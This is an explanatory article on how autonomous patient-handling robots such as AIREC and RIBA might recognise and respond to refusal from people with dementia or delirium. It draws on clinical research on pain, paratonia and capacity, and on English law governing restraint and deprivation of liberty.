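# How a patient-handling robot should respond to refusal from a confused or impaired person

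## What is a patient-handling robot, and what can one do today?

A patient-handling robot is a machine that lifts, turns or seats a person who cannot easily move alone. Staff in hospitals and care homes still do most of this work by hand or with hoists, and many of the people they move have dementia or are confused through illness. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia has lain on her left side for some hours, and a robot reaches under her back to turn her. She says no and takes hold of the bed rail. A nurse would probably stop, speak to her and try to find out what is wrong, but the robot's response depends on what its designers have built it to do.

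Her "no" is a refusal, which here means any expression, in words or behaviour, that a person does not want a movement someone has proposed or begun. Her grip on the rail is resistance, meaning physical opposition to being moved. Resistance may express a decision, fear or pain, or it may be only a reflex, and an onlooker often cannot tell which.

### Why people need moving

The movement in that scene is repositioning, which means turning or shifting a person in a bed or chair. Lying still for a long time keeps pressure on the same patches of skin, which reduces their blood supply and can cause a pressure injury (a bedsore). A transfer moves a person from one surface to another, usually from bed to wheelchair, so they can get to the toilet, the dining table and other people. Staying in bed also causes muscle loss. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications*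 (St-Onge, Lalonde and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which up to 65% of patients who spent a week or more in short-term hospital care grew weak through immobility.

Carers lift patients from bed to wheelchair about 40 times a day on average, and this is a major cause of lower back pain, according to *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015), a press release from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. This strain and the shortage of carers are the usual arguments for robots. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) adds that patients have a reason to want them too, because a person who needs a carer for every transfer can only move when a carer is free.

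Dementia is a lasting and usually progressive loss of memory, reasoning and language, most often from Alzheimer's disease or damage to the brain's blood vessels. Delirium is acute confusion that comes and goes over hours or days. An infection, an operation or a new medicine can bring it on, and it often clears once staff treat the cause. People with dementia are especially prone to delirium, so one person may have both. When a person with dementia refuses a transfer, what they wanted last week is at least some guide to what they want today. But a delirious patient may accept a transfer in the morning, refuse it in terror at noon and accept it again by evening.

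### The kinds of machine

A hoist raises a person in a fabric sling, and a stand-up aid brings a seated person to their feet. The simplest stand-up aids have no motor, so staff supply the effort while the frame steadies the patient's knees. According to St-Onge and colleagues, motorised ones can lift the whole body along a fixed path at low speed. Their drive is not "backdrivable", meaning that pushing on the arm does not move it, so a patient cannot slow the machine by pushing against it. The carer starts it, usually with a hand control, and stops it.

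St-Onge and colleagues built a prototype that gives the patient more say in the movement. In three of its four modes, it controls how much force it adds and lets the patient choose the path, so they can lean forward and rise in their own way. The fourth mode, for patients too weak to take part, goes back to the fixed path, which leaves the weakest patients with the least control. The group tried the device on healthy adults and tested the transfer mode only with weight plates.

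Robotic beds avoid the need to lift the patient. The World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018) describes Panasonic's Resyone, a carer-operated bed that splits in two so that one half becomes a wheelchair. Beds that tilt a patient from side to side on a timer are only partly under staff control, because staff set the schedule but the bed starts each turn by itself. The same article describes HAL, a powered support that a carer wears around the lower back. The carer still does the lifting, with both hands on the patient, and can feel the patient stiffen.

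Humanoid robots lift patients with their arms, roughly as a person would. Who starts and stops the movement depends on the robot. Over the past two decades, more of that control has shifted from the carer to the robot.

### From RI-MAN to AIREC

The first patient-handling robots came from Japan. Miller and colleagues recount that RI-MAN, RIBA and TWENDY-ONE moved people from bed to chair in demonstrations between 2006 and 2015. All three robots followed paths that engineers had set beforehand. A carer still did key parts of the job, such as lifting the legs, and adjusted the movement to the person's height.

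RIKEN's *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009) announced RIBA as able to carry a patient of up to 61 kg from a bed to a wheelchair and back. Its successor could lift 80 kg from a futon on the floor, according to RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011). RIBA-II had sheets of rubber touch sensors on its arms and chest. Some measured the forces between the robot and the person in its arms, while others, on another side of the arms, let a carer guide the robot by touch. ROBEAR followed in 2015. It weighed 140 kg, compared with 230 kg for RIBA-II, and its joints were backdrivable, so an outside force fed back quickly into the movement and softened it.

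None of the three reached the market through RIKEN. The 2009 and 2011 announcements said sales were expected in the near future. The 2015 announcement acknowledged that no care facility yet had a robot doing this task, and an addendum a few months later said that the research centre had closed and the project there had ended.

Later work tried to have the robot move the person without a carer's help. In *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention* (2024), Miyake, Saito and colleagues used a humanoid robot called Dry-AIREC to raise a mannequin from lying on its back to sitting up. They trained a neural network on nine demonstrations by a human operator. In 30 attempts at bed heights not included in the training, the robot got its hand behind the mannequin's back 29 times and completed the lift 27 times. The mannequin was 180 cm tall but weighed 8 kg, perhaps a tenth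 of what a man of that height would weigh.

Earlier robots for turning a person in bed, the task in the opening scene, needed the patient to move onto their side or bend a knee first, or were tested on unrealistic dummies, according to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Needing a bent knee is a crude safeguard, because a patient who does not want to turn can leave the leg straight. The 2026 work aims to turn patients without their help, which would remove that safeguard. Its evidence comes from computer models of human bodies, some of them based on scans of real people.

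In November 2026 Miller and colleagues reported what they believe to be the first bed-to-wheelchair transfer of a medical mannequin by a humanoid with no human intervention. The robot, AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care), has a wheeled base and 35 powered directions of movement. The trial took place in a replica bedroom with a hospital bed and an ordinary wheelchair. AIREC slid its arms under the mannequin, lifted it, carried it to the chair, set it down and let go. It did this with the chair in two positions.

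The mannequin in this trial was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, and the researchers had loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to control its limbs. The controller had learned the task in simulation. The physical robot, AIREC, replayed movements recorded there at a third of their original speed. It did this "open-loop", without using its sensors to correct the movements, so it did not react to the mannequin. The bed, chair and mannequin had to be in the same positions as in the simulation. Even then, the same recording did not always give the same result, and some runs failed. The paper gives no success rate for the physical robot. It presents the trial as evidence that the learned movement is physically possible, not as a full test of the system on hardware.

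AIREC is also too weak to lift most adults, because its joints limit it to a load of about 35 kg. To hold a 50 kg person half a metre in front of it, along with the weight of its own arm, it would need about 375 newton metres of torque (turning force) from each shoulder motor, and the present motors are rated for 220. The 375 figure appears to be based on each shoulder carrying the whole person. If the shoulders shared the load equally, each would need closer to 250, which is still above the rating. Stronger motors exist, and Miller and colleagues treat the lack of strength as an engineering matter. They consider safety the deeper problem, because there is no guarantee with a typical neural network that a small change in the situation will not cause a dangerous movement. They also say later versions must have touch sensing over the whole body.

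### What care homes use now

Robots in care homes today mostly talk, entertain or monitor residents. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues reviewed the field in October 2026 in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* and found that most deployments in care homes involve little or no physical handling. The review lists patient transfers among future uses. The robots that recur in it are Pepper, a talking humanoid; PARO, a robotic seal that can calm people with dementia; temi, a screen on wheels for video calls; and ElliQ, a tabletop companion for people at home.

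Japan has promoted care robots for longer than most countries. Its health ministry (MHLW) surveyed care services between September and November 2025 and reported the results in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). Of 2,565 residential and overnight services, 15.8% had transfer-support devices and 47.2% had monitoring devices. The ministry defines transfer-support devices as equipment that assists the carer's own movement, whether or not the carer wears it, so the 15.8% figure doesn't measure how many homes have robots that lift residents. Only about a third of the services that received the survey answered, and if keen adopters were more likely to reply, the true shares are lower. Of 903 services that had acquired a transfer-support device, 18.7% had stopped using it, compared with 1.8% for monitoring devices.

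News reports and companies sometimes suggest that robots can do more than this. An article on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), reports the limits of the AIREC trial correctly but also states that RIBA-II lifted a patient independently in 2011. RIKEN's own description, which includes sensors for an operator, does not support that. The article also says that humanoids from the company Shenzhen Zuowei help disabled older people with transfers, bathing and using the toilet, and that care homes in several places are piloting similar products. It names no trial or care home, so these claims are unverified for now. In Japan, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a company press release, announces a 300 million yen investment and a plan for humanoids to support care home staff, with experiments under way since July 2026,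 but this does not establish that a robot is lifting residents.

Researchers closer to the work are more cautious. One who interviewed developers for an Asia Times article judged that robots are still a long way from feeding, washing and supporting people as human carers do, though the article lists help with lifting among the uses most likely to spread. Alexander König, a professor of robotics in Munich, expects no great breakthrough before 2036, according to ntv's *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026). The pace of AI in 2026 makes any such date uncertain, but developers still have to work out the motors and touch sensing and run trials with real people.

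### When no carer is in the loop

Deference means stopping, or not starting, because the person refuses. A hoist needs no engineering for this, because the carer who hears the refusal also holds the control. RIBA kept that arrangement, since a carer stood beside it and took part in the lift. The AIREC trial removed the carer but needed no substitute, because it used a mannequin, which cannot refuse.

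AIREC stops automatically when it is close to tipping over, when a joint strays too far from its commanded position, or when a joint needs more torque than its limit allows. These stops protect the robot's balance and motors. A patient who struggled hard might trigger one, but only by accident. In the trial, the robot often stopped while lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair, which would leave a real person half in the robot's arms and half in the seat.

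The simulation results bear more directly on refusal. Miller and colleagues wanted a controller that could cope with spasms and tremors, so they applied random pushes of 300 to 500 newtons, about the weight of 30 to 50 kg, to the simulated person's chest. Training under these pushes produced a tighter hold, with the robot's left hand wrapped over the person's shoulder and the person's body closer to its torso. A spasm could put much the same push on the robot's arms as a woman pushing it away because she does not want to go. The tighter hold could prevent a fall during a spasm, but for the woman it is restraint, the use of force to do what she resists.

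Having a human operate the robot remotely is not a simple solution. When the same researchers had an expert steer AIREC through the lift by remote control, the mannequin kept slipping faster than the operator could react. A human could still watch and hold a stop button, and *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposed scheme for certifying autonomous healthcare systems one task at a time, assumes something similar. Its illustrative profile for wheelchair transfer requires continuous supervision and covers only patients whose cognitive state allows them to communicate consent signals. That restriction is sensible for a first machine, but it excludes many of the people who most need lifting, quite possibly including the woman at the bed rail, who clearly says "no" but may not understand the question. Before a robot can move her without a carer at the controls, its designers have to decide what it should treat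 as a refusal and how it should respond.

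## What can it mean when a confused person refuses to be moved?

A person with dementia may resist being turned in bed for many reasons, but research mostly counts the resistance as refusal whatever the reason. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* points out that the word "refusal" implies a deliberate act, yet carers see behaviours such as stiffening the body and gripping things as refusals.

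Estimates of how common refusals are depend heavily on the setting and on what researchers count. *Understanding and reducing refusals of personal care in dementia* (Backhouse, 2021) cites American studies that found refusals in 12% of residents per week in residential care, and in 17% and 28% of nursing home residents. *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia* (Shaw, Ward and colleagues, 2021) reports refusals in 48.9% of 88 care encounters observed in an American hospital. Most of this research concerns washing, dressing, meals and other personal care, so it is only a rough guide to how often people would refuse a transfer.

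Backhouse notes that refusals, unlike general agitation, happen only while someone is giving care. So when a person shouts while being moved, a nurse can first step back. If the shouting stops, the cause was probably the movement or the way she was doing it. If it continues, she has to look for another cause, such as pain that is present even at rest.

### Preference, fear and misunderstanding

The woman at the bed rail may simply not want to turn. Someone who has slept on her left side for sixty years may still want to when she can no longer explain it. A clinician would look for a consistent pattern, such as refusing at the same hour or in the same position, and ask her family whether they recognise it. The usual response is to fit the care to the preference by coming back later or turning her only partway. Backhouse suggests that carers ask themselves whether the task has to be done that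 day.

Fear of falling tends to show when the person's weight shifts. She grabs whatever is fixed and may let go once she feels supported. A patient rolled from behind cannot see where she will land, so the response is to give her more support and tell her what is coming before moving her.

Some people resist because they do not understand what the carer wants. Lagerlund, Thunborg and Sandborgh (2022), in *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads*, filmed a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who had great trouble sitting down on the toilet. She had the strength and balance to do it and showed no sign of pain. But when carers guided her physically, she often gripped the toilet handles and would not let go, which an onlooker could easily have taken for a decision not to sit. The researchers thought she could not interpret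 the instructions or tell what the movement was for, and she seldom wore her glasses. Staff then put her glasses on for her, folded one handle out of the way and stood on her right, where she had seemed to follow them better. She resisted somewhat less afterwards, though her behaviour varied so much that this could be chance.

Other people object to the carer or the carer's manner. Regier, Choi and Gitlin (2019), in *Rejection of Care in Persons with Dementia*, studied 250 people and found that refusal was associated with a more distant relationship with the carer and a more negative way of speaking. In the hospital encounters, Shaw and colleagues classed 28.7% of the time nurses spent talking to patients as "elderspeak", a kind of baby talk. Nearly every encounter contained some elderspeak but only half included a refusal, so its presence alone cannot explain why some patients refused. A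 practical check is whether the patient accepts the same movement from someone else. The patient might accept being turned by any nurse and object only to the robot.

A patient may also refuse because of a false belief. She may think the nurse is a burglar, or be sure that someone has already turned her. A clinician would ask her what she thinks is happening and ask the staff how long she has thought so. A belief that began yesterday suggests delirium, and staff should then look for an infection or a new medicine. Meanwhile, reassuring her is more likely to help than arguing with her.

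### Pain

A patient who is comfortable lying still may be in pain as soon as someone moves her hip. If she cannot say so, staff have to judge from her behaviour, for example with the PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia) scale. An observer gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for breathing, facial expression, body language, negative sounds such as moaning, and how hard the person is to console, for a total between 0 and 10. Scoring takes about two minutes, according to *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, a hospital study that treated a score of 2 or more as a sign of pain.

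That study scored patients at rest and again after movement. If the woman scores 0 lying still and 5 during the turn, grimacing and crying out as her hip rolls, the turn is the likely source of the pain. Staff would stop, examine the hip and perhaps give pain relief some time before trying again.

Another scale, MOBID-2, makes movement part of the test. *Does paracetamol improve quality of life, discomfort, pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms* describes how the carer watches for signs of pain while moving the person's hands, arms and legs, turning the person onto each side and sitting them on the edge of the bed. A total score of 3 or more out of 10 counts as clinically relevant.

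Different observers mostly give the same PAINAD score. The review *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia* reports agreement between raters of 0.79 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but rates the overall evidence for the scale as limited. Two observers can also agree about what a patient did and both be wrong about why. Six of the 24 items on PACSLAC-D, a Dutch pain checklist, are about resistance, so a frightened person who pushes a nurse away can score as if she were in pain.

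Rating scales can also miss discomfort. The second patient in the study by Lagerlund and colleagues was an 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, fibromyalgia and back pain. Her carers said that she tensed her whole body and cried out when they turned her in bed. From film, the researchers rated her discomfort as high, but they scored her 0 on both PAINAD and a separate scale of resistance. A low score on one scale is therefore weak evidence that a patient is content.

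### Paratonia

That woman had paratonia, an involuntary stiffening when someone else moves the body. *Passive movement therapy in patients with moderate to severe paratonia* (Hobbelen, Verhey and colleagues, 2007) gives a definition based on expert consensus. The resistance varies with speed, so a slow movement meets little resistance and a fast one meets a lot. It can occur in any direction, and it increases as dementia progresses. To diagnose paratonia, the examiner must feel the resistance either in two directions in one limb or in two different limbs.

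Early in dementia, paratonia often makes the muscles help a movement rather than resist it, without the person intending it. *Electromyographic Patterns of Paratonia in Normal Subjects* (Marinelli, Trompetto and colleagues, 2022) compared patients with healthy older people. Those with mild cognitive impairment scored higher for involuntary helping, and those with Alzheimer's disease scored higher for involuntary opposition. Involuntary helping could mislead a robot as badly as stiffening, because an arm that moves easily looks like cooperation even though the person may not have agreed to be moved.

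Hobbelen and colleagues put the prevalence of paratonia at 5% in the early stages of dementia, 100% in the advanced stages, and about 80% among people with dementia in Dutch nursing homes. For the stages in between, Hobbelen, Tan and colleagues (2011) followed 204 people for a year in *Prevalence, incidence and risk factors of paratonia in patients with dementia*. At the start, 71 of them (34.8%) had paratonia, and another 51 developed it during the year.

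The figure for early dementia may be too low. *Paratonia is inversely correlated to premotor areas perfusion*, by Marinelli, Diotti and colleagues (November 2026), reported on 21 people with Alzheimer's disease, most mildly impaired. An ordinary examination found paratonia in 19, but that count includes the form in which the person helps the movement. Sixteen opposed the movement, most only slightly. All 21 came from one memory clinic.

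The same research group had earlier measured the effect of speed. In *Electromyographic assessment of paratonia* (2017), Marinelli, Mori and colleagues asked ten seated patients to relax while an examiner bent and straightened each patient's elbow at about 130 or 217 degrees per second. Electrodes recorded activity in the arm muscles. The activity opposing the movement was stronger at the higher speed. Paratonia also built up over repeated movements, but not when the examiner paused between them. Spasticity, a stiffness that often follows a stroke, also increases with speed but fades with repetition. The rigidity of Parkinson's disease stays much the same at any speed.

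The recordings also differed from those of deliberate movement. Muscle activity usually began about a tenth of a second after the arm started to move, and it lacked the three-part pattern of bursts that voluntary movement produces. Some bursts began with the movement or slightly before it, perhaps because the patient expected it, so timing is not a perfect guide.

A nurse can check for paratonia without electrodes by changing how fast she moves the patient's arm. If the stiffness eases when she moves the arm slowly and returns when she speeds up, paratonia is likely. Deliberate resistance tends to have a target. The patient pushes the nurse's hand, follows it when it moves, or starts resisting before anyone has touched her. Trained assessors agree fairly well about who has paratonia. *Diagnosing paratonia in the demented elderly* (Hobbelen, Koopmans and colleagues, 2008) tested a standard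 examination for it and found agreement (Cohen's kappa) between 0.625 and 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the assessors were agreeing on whether a patient has paratonia, and a patient who has it can still push someone away on purpose.

A person can refuse to be moved and stiffen involuntarily at the same time. Paratonia varies with how relaxed the person is, according to *A Randomized, Placebo Controlled Pilot Trial of Botulinum Toxin for Paratonic Rigidity*, so a woman who is frightened and does not want to turn may also stiffen involuntarily. A diagnosis of paratonia is therefore no reason to disregard her refusal.

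Researchers suspect that the frontal lobes normally dampen these automatic responses and do so less well as dementia progresses. In the 2026 study, Marinelli and colleagues found more paratonia in people with less blood flow to part of the left frontal lobe. For *Neurophysiological correlates of passive movements are speed- and type-dependent*, Veldman, Kwant and colleagues (2026) recorded healthy adults' brain activity while moving their arms. Signs of frontal inhibition were stronger during slower movements and 17% stronger when the examiner paused between movements. Neither study proves the mechanism, but both fit the usual advice to move these patients slowly.

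The 83-year-old woman seems to have benefited from that advice. Lagerlund and colleagues had one carer hold her hands, keep eye contact, tell her what was about to happen and wait, while a second carer pulled the sliding sheet. They also split the turn into stages, and the median time rose from 57 to 137 seconds. Her body showed less discomfort in all six films made after the change than in any of the six made before it, and the carers found the work slightly less strenuous. This is one patient, and the staff changed several things at once, so the slower pace may not explain all of the improvement. Still, if a robot turned her in 57 seconds, it might well make her stiffen and then have to interpret that stiffness.

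### Who refuses most often

Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2022), in *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance*, examined many possible factors together. They studied 130 pairs in England, each a person with advanced dementia and a relative or care worker who regularly helped them. The carers reported which of 13 refusal behaviours, such as saying no, clamping the jaw or pushing the carer away, they had seen in the past month. Carers had seen at least one in 88 of the 129 pairs with usable answers.

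Two factors stood out after the researchers adjusted for the others. Each extra point on a 54-point scale of independence in daily activities was associated with 0.11 fewer refusal behaviours, and each extra point on an agitation scale running from 29 to 203 was associated with 0.11 more. Two people ten points apart on either scale would differ by about one refusal behaviour out of 13. On average, the people who most need lifting therefore also refuse the most.

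The researchers had expected fewer refusals with professional carers and with carers who had dementia training, but found almost no difference in the average score for either (standardised effect sizes of 0.068 and 0.086, where 0.2 usually counts as small). However, only 24 of the pairs came from care homes, and the margin of error for that comparison was about one and a half behaviours either way. The raw counts also suggest a difference, since 22 of the 24 care home residents had refused at least once, compared with 66 of the 105 people living at home. Care home residents may have been more dependent to begin with.

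The cross-sectional study measured everything at one time, so it cannot separate cause from effect. Agitation may lead people to refuse care, but carers who press on despite a refusal may also make people agitated. Part of the link may come from the questionnaires, because pushing counts towards both scores. More dependent people also receive more care, so they have more occasions to refuse it. The researchers did not measure pain or delirium, two of the causes a clinician would check first.

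### "May I turn you onto your side?"

Knowing why a person refuses does not settle whether they can make the decision. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for this, which Backhouse summarises. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. The assessor starts by assuming that the person has capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove otherwise. The assessor must also do everything possible to help the person decide.

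The information is fairly simple for the woman who has lain on her left side for some hours. A nurse might tell her that her skin could get sore if she stays there, that turning will take a minute or two, and that someone will hold her throughout. To show that she understands, she only needs to put the main point in her own words, such as "you want to shift me so I don't get a sore", without knowing how pressure damages skin.

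Retaining the information means keeping it in mind until she has answered. Even if she has forgotten the conversation by lunchtime, she may still have had capacity when she made the decision.

Whether a patient can weigh the information is usually harder to judge. If she says her hip hurts more than a sore would and she would rather wait until after tea, she has compared the two and chosen, even if the nurse disagrees. If she says there is no floor on that side of the bed and she will fall through, she may have understood every word and still be unable to weigh what she was told, because the false belief overrides everything else. If she only repeats "no", the nurse has learned little about her capacity and should try again with shorter sentences, a gesture or a familiar colleague.

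A woman who cannot speak after a stroke may still have full capacity, because she can communicate by nodding, squeezing a hand or pointing. A robot that accepted only spoken answers would fail her.

The result of a capacity assessment applies only to this turn at this time. A woman may be able to decide about being turned even if she can't decide about an operation. The same test applies if she says "yes", although staff are less likely to question an answer that lets them get on with the work. If she lacks capacity, that alone doesn't permit anyone to turn her by force, because the law then requires a decision in her best interests.

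Clinicians do not always agree about capacity. They are unlikely to disagree about a patient who discusses the plan sensibly, or about one who cannot respond at all. For people in between, the assessor has to judge how much understanding is enough, because the four-part test has no points or cut-off. High agreement on PAINAD scores does not imply similar agreement on capacity, because PAINAD observers rate behaviour they can see. Two assessors may also word the question differently, or ask it at different hours, when the patient may be more or less confused.

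### When the answer changes within a day

Timing matters especially with delirium. Suppose the woman also has a urine infection that has made her delirious. At eight in the morning she follows the explanation and agrees to the turn. At noon she believes the nurse is trying to throw her out of bed, and she fights. By six in the evening she is calm again, remembers being frightened, and asks for a pillow behind her back before anyone moves her. She probably had capacity for this decision at eight and at six, but not at noon.

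Her agreement at eight is useful evidence of what she wants when she is thinking clearly, but it does not cover the turn at noon. Her confusion at noon also does not justify ignoring what she says at six. If the turn can safely wait, staff can ask again when she is clearer. In the meantime, they should treat the delirium, since the refusal at noon may be its first visible sign.

Delirium can also make a person quiet. In the hypoactive form, the patient is drowsy, withdrawn and slow to respond. She may lie still while someone turns her and neither help nor object. Staff can easily mistake her for an undemanding patient, and a robot that stops only when it detects a refusal would go ahead with the move.

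A patient who does not respond has not agreed to be moved, because assent needs some positive sign. When Lagerlund and colleagues asked people with dementia for permission to film them, they looked for a spoken yes or a nonverbal sign of willingness, gave each person time to respond, and left out anyone whose wishes were uncertain. A nurse can do much the same before turning a patient by saying her name, explaining what is about to happen and waiting for a look, a word or a movement in reply. If a patient who answered yesterday gives no reply today, the nurse should have her checked for delirium.

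## When does the law allow someone to be moved against their resistance?

In England and Wales, an adult with capacity may refuse to be moved for any reason or none. Judges developed this rule in cases about medical treatment, but it applies equally to turning someone in bed, because touching a person without consent is battery, a civil wrong that can also be a crime. If the woman at the bed rail has capacity and says no, the nurse has to leave her on her left side even if a sore is likely. The nurse can explain the risk again, suggest a different position or come back in an hour, but she can't prise the woman's hand off the rail.

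If the woman lacks capacity, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies. It protects carers from legal action over a particular act if they meet certain conditions, which are stricter when the person resists. It does not give carers a general power to move people.

### The conditions for any act of care

The law presumes that the woman has capacity until someone shows, using the four-part test, that she more likely than not lacks it. Her age or diagnosis alone isn't enough to show this, so a nurse can't skip the conversation just because the notes record advanced dementia.

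Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects the nurse if she meets certain conditions. She must take reasonable steps to find out whether the woman can decide about the turn, and must reasonably believe that the woman cannot and that turning her is in her best interests. According to the official notes on section 5, the nurse is then in the same legal position as if the woman had been able to consent and had done so. But consent is no defence to negligence, so the woman can still sue if the nurse rolls her carelessly and breaks her wrist.

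A sincere belief can still be unreasonable. *Law and Guidance in Relation to Restraint*, a paper by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, describes a case in which police officers restrained an autistic boy after taking him out of a swimming pool. The officers relied on the Act and lost. The Court of Appeal held in 2013 that they could have consulted his carers before touching him, though it accepted that an emergency may leave less time for this. Turning someone in bed is rarely an emergency, so if the day staff know that the woman accepts being turned after a cup of tea, a night nurse who never asked them would struggle to show that her belief was reasonable. Whoever is legally responsible for a robot would have the same difficulty if the robot had no access to what the day staff know.

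Best interests, under section 4, covers more than medical benefit. The decision-maker must weigh all the relevant circumstances, including the woman's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. The decision-maker must also encourage her to take part, consult family and carers where practicable, and consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity. For the patient with delirium who fights at noon and is calm by six, this last requirement is a legal reason to wait if the turn can safely be put off.

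The Act does not rank these factors. In July 2026 Judge Owens applied them in *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, in the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people who lack capacity. P, a woman in her twenties with a learning disability, had said at different times that she wanted to live with her grandmother, her parents or her advocate. The judge accepted that a person's wishes are always significant but held that their weight depends on the case. Because P's wishes were so inconsistent, the judge did not treat what she had told her grandmother as decisive. If a woman has refused to lie on her right side every night for months, her wish is much clearer and should count for more, even if she can't explain it.

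### When the person resists

Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a carer restrains a person if she uses or threatens force to do something the person resists, or if she restricts the person's movement, whether or not they resist. Rolling the woman over while she grips the rail is therefore restraint, and so is threatening to fetch two more nurses to do it.

Even mild measures can count as restraint. The official notes on section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give the example of putting a seat belt on someone in a car. By the same reasoning, a robot that carries a woman in a hold she cannot get out of may be restraining her, even if she lies quietly.

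The Act does not define "resists", which leaves some doubt about whether the word covers paratonia, in which a person's muscles stiffen involuntarily. The person may not be opposing the move, but a carer often can't tell, so it is safer to treat the stiffening as resistance and meet the stricter conditions.

Section 5 protects a carer who restrains someone only if she reasonably believes the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and only if it is proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. A draft revision of the Act's Code of Practice, quoted by 39 Essex Chambers, states that carers must not use restraint just to do something more easily.

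Suppose the woman's skin is intact, she is on a pressure-relieving mattress and she shifted a little by herself an hour ago. She might develop a sore eventually, but the nurse could come back in half an hour, so forcing her now is not necessary.

Now suppose she has an open sore on her left hip that is getting worse. She has refused all afternoon, and staff have tried a different nurse, pain relief and a smaller movement. Some force may now be necessary, but it still has to be proportionate. It would probably be proportionate for one nurse to ease her a few degrees off the sore while another talks to her. If that is enough to relieve the sore, pulling her fingers off the rail and rolling her right over would be disproportionate.

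These conditions apply throughout the movement. According to the official notes, a carer must use the minimum restraint and must reduce it if the risk of harm falls. Once the pressure is off the sore, force is no longer justified, even if the turn is only half complete. A robot that could only finish a turn or abandon it would have trouble complying.

Department of Health guidance from 2014, also quoted by 39 Essex Chambers, limits how a carer may hold someone. It forbids deliberate restraint that affects breathing, and techniques that put pressure on the neck, rib cage or abdomen. AIREC's designers would have to show that the tighter hold the robot learned in simulation does not press on a struggling person's chest.

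Restraint under section 6 needs no advance approval. The nurse decides at the bedside whether it is necessary and proportionate, and a court considers her decision only if someone later brings a case. 39 Essex Chambers, writing mainly about people with learning disabilities, notes that courts rarely look closely at individual episodes unless the restraint is very frequent or intensive.

### Advance decisions and attorneys

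An adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment in case they later lose capacity. If the decision is valid and covers the situation, it has the same force as a refusal made at the time, and section 5 does not protect anyone who ignores it. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk.

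A person probably cannot use an advance decision to refuse repositioning. Advance decisions cover treatment, and under the Code of Practice they cannot rule out basic care such as warmth and cleanliness. Turning someone to protect her skin looks more like basic care, although it is arguably treatment when it is part of a plan for an existing wound. If a woman wrote "do not turn me at night" five years ago, her statement may therefore not bind the nurse. The nurse still has to consider it as evidence of the woman's wishes, because section 4 specifically mentions written statements made while a person had capacity.

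A person can also choose someone to decide for them by granting a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. If the woman has made her daughter her attorney, the daughter can refuse the turn on her behalf once she has lost capacity, and the nurse can't rely on section 5 to override that decision. The Court of Protection can also appoint a deputy with similar authority. A daughter who is neither attorney nor deputy has a right to be consulted where practicable, but she cannot forbid or authorise the turn.

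Attorneys must act in the person's best interests. If a nurse thinks the daughter is not doing so, the dispute can go to court. In the meantime, section 6 allows staff to give life-sustaining treatment or do what they reasonably believe necessary to prevent a serious deterioration. Even as attorney, the daughter can authorise restraint only where it is necessary to prevent harm and proportionate, the same conditions that apply to the nurse.

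### The Supreme Court ruling of June 2026

A separate body of law covers confinement. It applies when a person's living situation as a whole deprives them of liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Sections 5 and 6 are then not enough, and the arrangement needs its own authorisation. Hospitals and care homes use the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS), which provide two independent assessors, a representative for the person and a way to challenge the arrangement in court, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*.

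For twelve years the test for confinement was fairly simple. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person who lacked capacity to decide where to live was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they were happy there. After that ruling, authorities in England and Wales treated about 400,000 people a year as deprived of their liberty, according to the New Law Journal.

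On 2 June 2026 seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (AGNI). Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise an official code so that people without capacity could consent to their care arrangements through their wishes and feelings. The Court decided this was lawful. It also replaced the old test with an assessment of many factors, none of them decisive alone, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, their purpose, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects.

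Under the ruling, a person who lacks capacity can give "valid consent" to confinement, but they must have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and be able to communicate whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt about this, nobody should infer consent. The government's guidance to care staff, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), adds that compliance does not automatically mean consent, and warns staff to consider whether sedation or fear is keeping someone quiet.

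The ruling does not change the conditions for using force during a single turn, which section 6 still governs. Confinement means being kept in a restricted space for a material period, whereas a turn takes a minute or two. The woman may be happy in the care home and still push the nurse away. Accepting the home is not consent to the turn, so the force still has to be necessary and proportionate.

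Repeated force can nevertheless be evidence of confinement. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene's (2026) summary of the judgment, *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, quotes the Court's view that overruling a person's objections may cause suffering and lead to physical restraint, and that these are likely to be clear indicators of confinement. But restraint alone does not establish a deprivation of liberty. Staff sometimes physically restrained MEG, one of the people in the 2014 case, to protect her or others. The Court now considers that she was not deprived of her liberty, because she was happy where she lived and her circumstances were as normal as possible.

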